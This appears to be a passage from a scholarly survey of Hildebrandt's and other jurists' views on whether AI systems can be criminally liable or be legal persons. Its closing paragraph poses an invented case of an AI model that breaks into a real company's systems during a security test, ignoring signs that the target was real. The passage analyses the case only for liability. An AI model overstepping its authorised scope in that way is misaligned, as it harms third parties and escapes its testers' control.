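It is unclear what result of the experiment would settle the matter. If a machine's conduct over many years could establish that it was eccentric, then behaviour is sufficient evidence and Dennett is mostly right. If it couldn't, the experiment has nothing to find out. Hildebrandt leans towards the first answer in a footnote on John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about someone who follows rules for manipulating Chinese characters without understanding them. She suggests that a machine that convinced a Chinese speaker for long enough may have learned to give the words meaning, though not quite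 the meaning they have for us.

Chatbots now use "I" and "you" correctly, but they learned to do so from vast amounts of text, so their correct use is much weaker evidence of self-awareness than Charlotte's. Dennett's stance may be more useful to a court for ruling machines out than for convicting them. If treating a system as self-aware doesn't help anyone predict what it will do, the court can rule it out. If it does help, that doesn't prove the system is self-aware, and the prosecution must still prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

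### From a fair trial to the vote

A machine that passed would be entitled to a fair trial, for the reasons Hildebrandt had already given for humans. In 2014 she argues that punishment also defines which behaviour counts as criminal, and that in a democracy anyone subject to criminal sanctions is entitled to belong to the constituency that decides this. She concludes that criminally liable artificial life forms would be entitled to vote and take part in government.

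This is wrong as a description of existing democracies. A Dutch court can try a tourist who steals a watch in Amsterdam, and foreigners who have lived in a country for decades usually cannot vote for its legislature. In most countries, teenagers can be prosecuted before they are old enough to vote. The state owes all of them a fair trial, but that doesn't include a right to vote.

Hildebrandt could say that she is describing an ideal, and that democracies wrong their long-term residents by denying them the vote. Many people would agree about residents, but few would say the same about tourists, who can vote at home and will soon leave. Residents have a claim to a vote because they live permanently under laws they had no part in making, and they would have it even if nobody ever accused them of anything. A machine that spent its whole existence under one country's laws would be more like a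 resident than a tourist. But then its claim to a vote would come from living under those laws, and its liability to punishment would add little to that claim.

The step also depends on how much of the criminal law is a political creation. In *Unlocking Morality from Criminal Law*, Brooks quotes Duff's essay from the 2011 volume, where Duff argues that the law selects which existing wrongs people must answer for in public, and does not itself make murder or rape wrong. If Duff is right, a state can call a visitor to account for murder without having consulted her, because she did not need a legislature to tell her that murder was wrong. The case for consulting her is stronger with speed limits, where the wrong depends on a rule somebody chose. Brooks rejects Duff's view, partly because he thinks modern societies share no single morality from which to select. His view leaves more of the criminal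 law open to political choice, which helps Hildebrandt, but she takes her account of censure from Duff.

Hildebrandt's premise may support a more modest conclusion. If everyone the state punishes must have some part in deciding what counts as a crime, the trial may already give them one. A foreign defendant can argue that the law does not cover what she did. If the court agrees, its ruling also settles what the offence means for citizens, so she has helped to define a crime without voting.

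## 2015–2026: her later views and the debate over punishing AI

### Agents without an inner life

In *Smart Technologies and the End(s) of Law* (2015), Hildebrandt adopted a broad definition of agency, in which an agent is anything that perceives its environment in terms of what it can do there and can act on it. Plants and thermostats both qualify. A thermostat registers the temperature only to determine whether to switch the heating on or off, and it needs no intentions to do this.

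She defended the definition in *The Artificial Intelligence of European Union Law* (2020). She argued that people now live among machines that adapt to their behaviour to change it, and that anyone who refuses to see these machines as agents is easier to manipulate. The definition also covers plants, which she saw as a further advantage because it reminds people that agents need not resemble humans.

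Being an agent in this sense is far from enough for guilt. Hildebrandt again describes human agency in terms of Plessner's eccentric positionality (which she now spells "ex-centric"), the capacity to look at oneself from the position of others.

Hildebrandt thinks machine learning works differently. For example, a developer who wants a program to recognise fraud assumes that some mathematical function links the details of a transaction to the right answer, and gives the program a range of candidate functions. The program searches for the one that makes the fewest errors on past cases. Nobody can train it on future cases, so nobody can be certain that it has found the right function. Hildebrandt concludes that such intelligence rests on mathematics rather than meaning, and that a machine cannot become ex-centric because it is "only ever executing code".

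This goes further than her 2014 chapter, where she did not think Plessner would have ruled out eccentricity in something non-biological and proposed an experiment to look for it. In 2020 she presented her conclusion as one about current machines, but her reason applies to any programmed machine, however advanced. She expressly included machines that alter their own programs.

The reason is also weak. A brain only fires neurons, and Hildebrandt herself pointed out in 2007 that nobody searches a murderer's brain for the guilty part. If an act can belong to a person although no single brain state understands it, executing code doesn't show that a machine understands nothing. Her better argument is that people become ex-centric by living in a shared world of institutions, such as marriage and money, which exist only because people keep using language to maintain them. Chatbots have since learned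 from an enormous written record of that world and talk to people in it every day, so it is less clear than it was in 2020 that they are not part of it.

### Legal personhood without blame

A legislature can make something a legal person without settling any of this. In her textbook *Law for Computer Scientists and Other Folk*, Hildebrandt (2020) notes that the law once denied slaves and women the status of legal subject, and she calls the recognition of all human beings a political decision. The law also gives legal personhood to companies and municipalities. It can grant personhood in one branch of law and withhold it in another, so a machine could be liable in private law and still be incapable of crime.

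In February 2017, the European Parliament voted 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions, to ask the European Commission to explore a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots. In the chapter *Legal Personhood for AI?*, Hildebrandt says that the main reason to consider such a status is that unpredictable systems can cause harm that neither the developer, the seller nor the user could foresee.

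She keeps her earlier view on criminal law. Criminal liability involves censure, which assumes a kind of moral agency that is "not obvious" in current autonomous systems. This is more cautious than her article of the same year, because it leaves open what later machines might be capable of. She adds that strict liability in private law need not involve moral blame.

Hildebrandt suggests that strict liability might "perhaps" apply to firms that sell inherently dangerous AI products or use them to provide a service. She warns against relying on victims' insurance alone, since people who cause harm might then get away with dangerous conduct at others' expense. In civil law, the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 covers software and lets injured people claim without proving fault, though they must still show that the product was defective.

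Hildebrandt expects private law liability, together with data protection, competition and consumer law, to "take the lead" in adapting the law to these technologies. In 2007 she had objected to leaving harm from such technologies to civil law. The two positions are compatible, because criminal law can still apply where civil law takes the lead.

Hildebrandt thought the old problems remained. In the textbook, she mentions smart fridges again and asks what counts as foreseeable when software learns, and how to trace causes through products that combine many components. In *Law as Information in the Era of Data-Driven Agency*, she also rejects the view that current legal techniques are flexible enough for drones and smart fridges, which she thinks comes naturally to lawyers. She argues that modern law grew up around the printing press and depends on people reading and interpreting texts.

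### Robots that can explain themselves

Hu (2019), in *Robot Criminals*, also starts from censure but reaches the opposite conclusion. Hu would allow courts to convict a robot that falls below society's minimum moral standards, provided it can make moral decisions, act on them and communicate its reasons. Labelling the robot a criminal condemns the wrong and may ease the emotional harm to victims. The people involved would remain liable for their own crimes, but sometimes no human is sufficiently at fault. Hu adds that convicting robots might help to identify the people who are at fault.

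Hildebrandt had published her conditions five years earlier, so her reply to Hu has to be inferred from them. Hu's robot would come closer to meeting them than a network of fridges, since it could hear a charge and say something in its defence. But a system can produce a plausible reason for a decision without having decided for that reason. People do this too, so this can't be the whole objection. Unlike Hu, Hildebrandt also requires the robot to have first-hand experience of seeing itself as others see it.

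The German criminal lawyer Tatjana Hörnle (2024) doubts that this experience is necessary. In *The Challenges of Human–Robot Interaction for Substantive Criminal Law*, she accepts that deterrence probably won't work on robots, because it works on someone who knows a rule and is tempted to break it. But blaming a wrongdoer is also a way to tell victims that somebody wronged them and it wasn't just bad luck. She thinks it might be enough for this purpose if a robot understood what people around it regard as right and wrong, and why, and adapted its behaviour, without feeling remorse or knowing what it is like to be hurt.

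This is close to what Hildebrandt calls double anticipation. A robot that understood how others judged its acts would satisfy most of her fourth condition, and she and Hörnle would then differ only over whether it must also be self-aware. A defender of Hildebrandt could reply that a robot without self-awareness receives blame merely as information about a rule. That would not trouble Hörnle, who thinks a wholly rational being needs only to take the message into account in its future decisions. On Duff's view, however, an offender who does no more than this has not yet faced what she did. Hörnle herself wonders whether the public would see a trial that ends without real punishment as a travesty.

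Others put less weight on blame. A project described in the Max Planck Institute's *Three Criminal Responsibility Paradigms for Artificial Intelligence Agency* examines whether the law could deter AI agents, as economists suppose it deters rational criminals, or educate them to do less harm, as parents educate children. In Hildebrandt's terms, deterring a machine that could not answer the charge would be discipline rather than punishment.

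### Guilt as something people attribute

Simmler and Markwalder (2018), in *Guilty Robots*, deny that guilt depends on any inner capacity. They consider robots whose harmful behaviour develops through learning and has no single source in the programming. They answer the traditional objection that such robots have no free will by arguing that nobody can prove humans have it either, and that criminal law relies on people treating one another as free.

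Their account of what criminal law is for draws on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann and the criminal lawyer Günther Jakobs. When a coffee machine stops working, its owner learns not to rely on it. When a neighbour steals her bicycle, she still insists that he should not have done it, and the state shows that she is right by punishing him. On this theory, someone can be guilty only if people hold him to the rules in this way, because otherwise his breaking a rule does not weaken it.

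Simmler and Markwalder acknowledge that robots did not pass this test in 2018. They think that could change as robots become more like humans, and they cite an experiment in which people avoided lying to a humanoid robot so as not to hurt its feelings. A legislature could not make this change just by calling robots electronic persons. A robot would not need to suffer from its punishment, because the purpose would be to reassure everyone else that the rule still holds.

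Evidence about public attitudes is mixed. In a June 2026 poll quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs Be People Too*, 77% of registered voters in the United States said that AI should always be treated as a tool under human control, and 11% thought that advanced systems should eventually be eligible for rights or personhood. Yet Weigend, in *Forms of Robot Liability*, reports research finding that a fairly large share of the public supported punishing robots, even though many people knew that this could not serve punishment's usual purposes. Some people seem willing to blame a machine without regarding it as a person, and it is unclear which of these attitudes should count for Simmler and Markwalder.

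Hildebrandt agrees with Simmler and Markwalder that legal personhood comes from law, not nature. But she connects the recognition of every human being with the idea that governments owe everyone equal respect and concern. Simmler and Markwalder explain how a society comes to treat something as a person, but not when it should. If the people of Autun sincerely held rats to the law, their theory gives no obvious reason to object to convicting the rats. The 2010 article's objection, that animals cannot explain themselves in court, applies whatever the townspeople believed.

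The legal theorist Jaap Hage takes the idea of attribution further, arguing that agency, causation and responsibility all depend on social practice. He argues that intentions, as conscious experiences, don't affect what physically happens, so it is not obvious why they should decide who is responsible. He thinks the decision to hold a human or a machine liable should depend on whether it has good consequences.

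Hildebrandt already accepts that causality is a matter of attribution. But Hage also allows that intentions probably have counterparts in the brain that affect what happens. A machine might have nothing that plays the same role, and this difference would have physical effects even if conscious experience had none. His conclusion also leaves little room for censure as Duff understands it, since a court that blames someone because blame is useful is not calling her to account for a wrong.

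### Why courts convict companies

Companies are a harder case for Hildebrandt, because many legal systems already convict them. A company has no self-awareness and cannot see itself through other people's eyes. If courts can still find it guilty, her fourth condition seems to apply only to machines. Simmler and Markwalder argue that if punishment made sense only when the offender could feel it, punishing companies would be pointless. Hildebrandt accepts in her textbook that prosecutors may charge companies with crimes. The 2010 article also accepted this, though it questioned whether organisations can act intentionally.

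Weigend explains why the comparison appeals to lawyers. When a manufacturer's defective cars kill people, something must have gone wrong in designing, testing or building them. The police may never learn who made the mistake, and the company is unlikely to help them. Convicting the company can bring victims redress and give the firm a reason to supervise its staff. The law treats the company as a responsible subject even though "everyone knows" that it cannot form an intent or understand punishment. When a machine has taught itself, prosecutors may again be unable to find a culprit. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Sarch and Abbott 2019) explores holding the AI itself criminally liable in such cases.

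But Weigend thinks companies differ from robots in ways that matter. A company makes decisions through its officers, and the threat of a fine can change what they decide. It can also compensate victims and reform itself through its managers. Engineers can retrain a robot, but current robots cannot feel punished or connect a punishment with something they did. Weigend allows that future robots might.

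This explains well why convicting companies is useful, but it doesn't show that a company can understand censure. Weigend concedes this. He describes corporate criminal liability as a product of "crime-preventive pragmatism" and doubts that moral blame makes sense when its target has no conscience. He also reports the objection that the burden of a fine falls on shareholders, creditors and employees, who may have done nothing wrong.

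Hildebrandt could agree with the critics and say that convicting a company is a form of regulation that uses the language of guilt. She could then keep her conditions unchanged, but she would have to say that American courts have misused that language for more than a century. Or she could say that a company has the necessary capacities through the people who act for it. Its directors know how others will see their decisions, can answer a charge and can change what the company does. A lawyer could speak for a robot too, but the lawyer did not make the robot's decision. If the robot's owner answered for it, the court would in effect be trying the owner.

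Neither reply appears in the 2010 article. Relying on the directors fits existing practice better, but it means that a defendant need not be self-aware if it acts through people who are. A household network could then qualify too if it had human members who made decisions for it, although such a network would be hard to distinguish from a company.

Hörnle raises the narrower possibility of holding robots liable for regulatory offences that require no fault, in legal systems that have them, citing Hildebrandt's 2011 chapter. This would resemble the administrative fines for registered software agents discussed in the 2010 article. It would also avoid much of the difficulty about censure, since such offences usually carry less blame.

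Not everyone who works on legal personhood more broadly is persuaded by the comparison with companies. In *From Slaves to Synths*, Chesterman (2026) distinguishes instrumental reasons for granting personhood, such as accountability and administrative efficiency, from reasons based on moral worth and autonomy. He finds neither kind sufficient for AI yet. Novelli, Floridi and Sartor write in *AI as Legal Persons* that courts are unlikely to grant AI personhood without legislation, and that current European rules generally resist it.

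### Programmers, users and firms

If a machine cannot be the defendant, prosecutors have to look at the people around it. Bo (2022), in *Are Programmers In or 'Out of' Control*, considers the programmers of self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. She argues that their control begins early in development and extends to the system's behavior in use. Some risks may be beyond programmers' control, but those they could understand and foresee may count as within it, which would narrow the responsibility gap.

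Hörnle is more reluctant to punish programmers. She thinks it might be reasonable to treat exposing the public to an unpredictable robot as negligent when such robots are new to the market. In the long run she would prefer strict licensing and civil compensation, and she would not punish people merely for developing or selling machines that learn. Licensing would at least put into practice Hildebrandt's warning that "we should think twice" before introducing such technology, because an identifiable authority would have to assess it first.

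Users have less influence over the design but may still bear heavy legal responsibility. In the same 2024 volume, Janneke de Snaijer examines surgeons in Switzerland who operate with the help of robots. According to Hörnle's summary of the chapter, the law requires surgeons to use new technology to improve their work but holds them unreasonably accountable for the robot's actions. Hörnle also asks how anyone can supervise a robot whose decisions people can no longer understand. The householder in the bread case had even less chance of supervising her fridge, because she did not know it was making decisions.

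Weigend would place more of the responsibility on firms. He proposes that a company answer for its robots much as it does for its employees, partly because firms might otherwise escape criminal liability by replacing workers with machines. The prosecution would have to prove that the company was at least negligent in programming, testing or supervising the robot, and that proper care would have prevented the harm, but it would not have to identify the individual who made the mistake. In the bread case, a manufacturer might be guilty if it had let its fridges exchange allergy data without testing what they did with it.

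Weigend wants this rule to cover harm caused by what a machine unforeseeably teaches itself, which is where the rule will be hardest to apply. If nobody could have foreseen what the machine would learn, it is difficult to show that the company could have prevented the harm. A prosecutor might still prove that the company failed to monitor the learning. If the company did monitor it properly, there would again be nobody to convict. Weigend seems willing to accept this to avoid discouraging useful machines.

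Suppose an AI model breaks into a real company's computers during a security test. The testers told it that it was in a simulation, but they accidentally connected it to the internet, and it disregarded signs that the company was real. Hildebrandt's conditions can be applied to this invented case, though she does not do so herself. A court could probably attribute the break-in to the model's actions, and the signs it disregarded might make the harm foreseeable. The court would have more trouble deciding whether the defendant was the model or one running copy of it, and the break-in alone would not show that the model was self-aware. The testers have all the capacities that Hildebrandt requires. Their guilt would depend on what they knew or should have noticed about the connection, and on whether the offence can be committed through carelessness.
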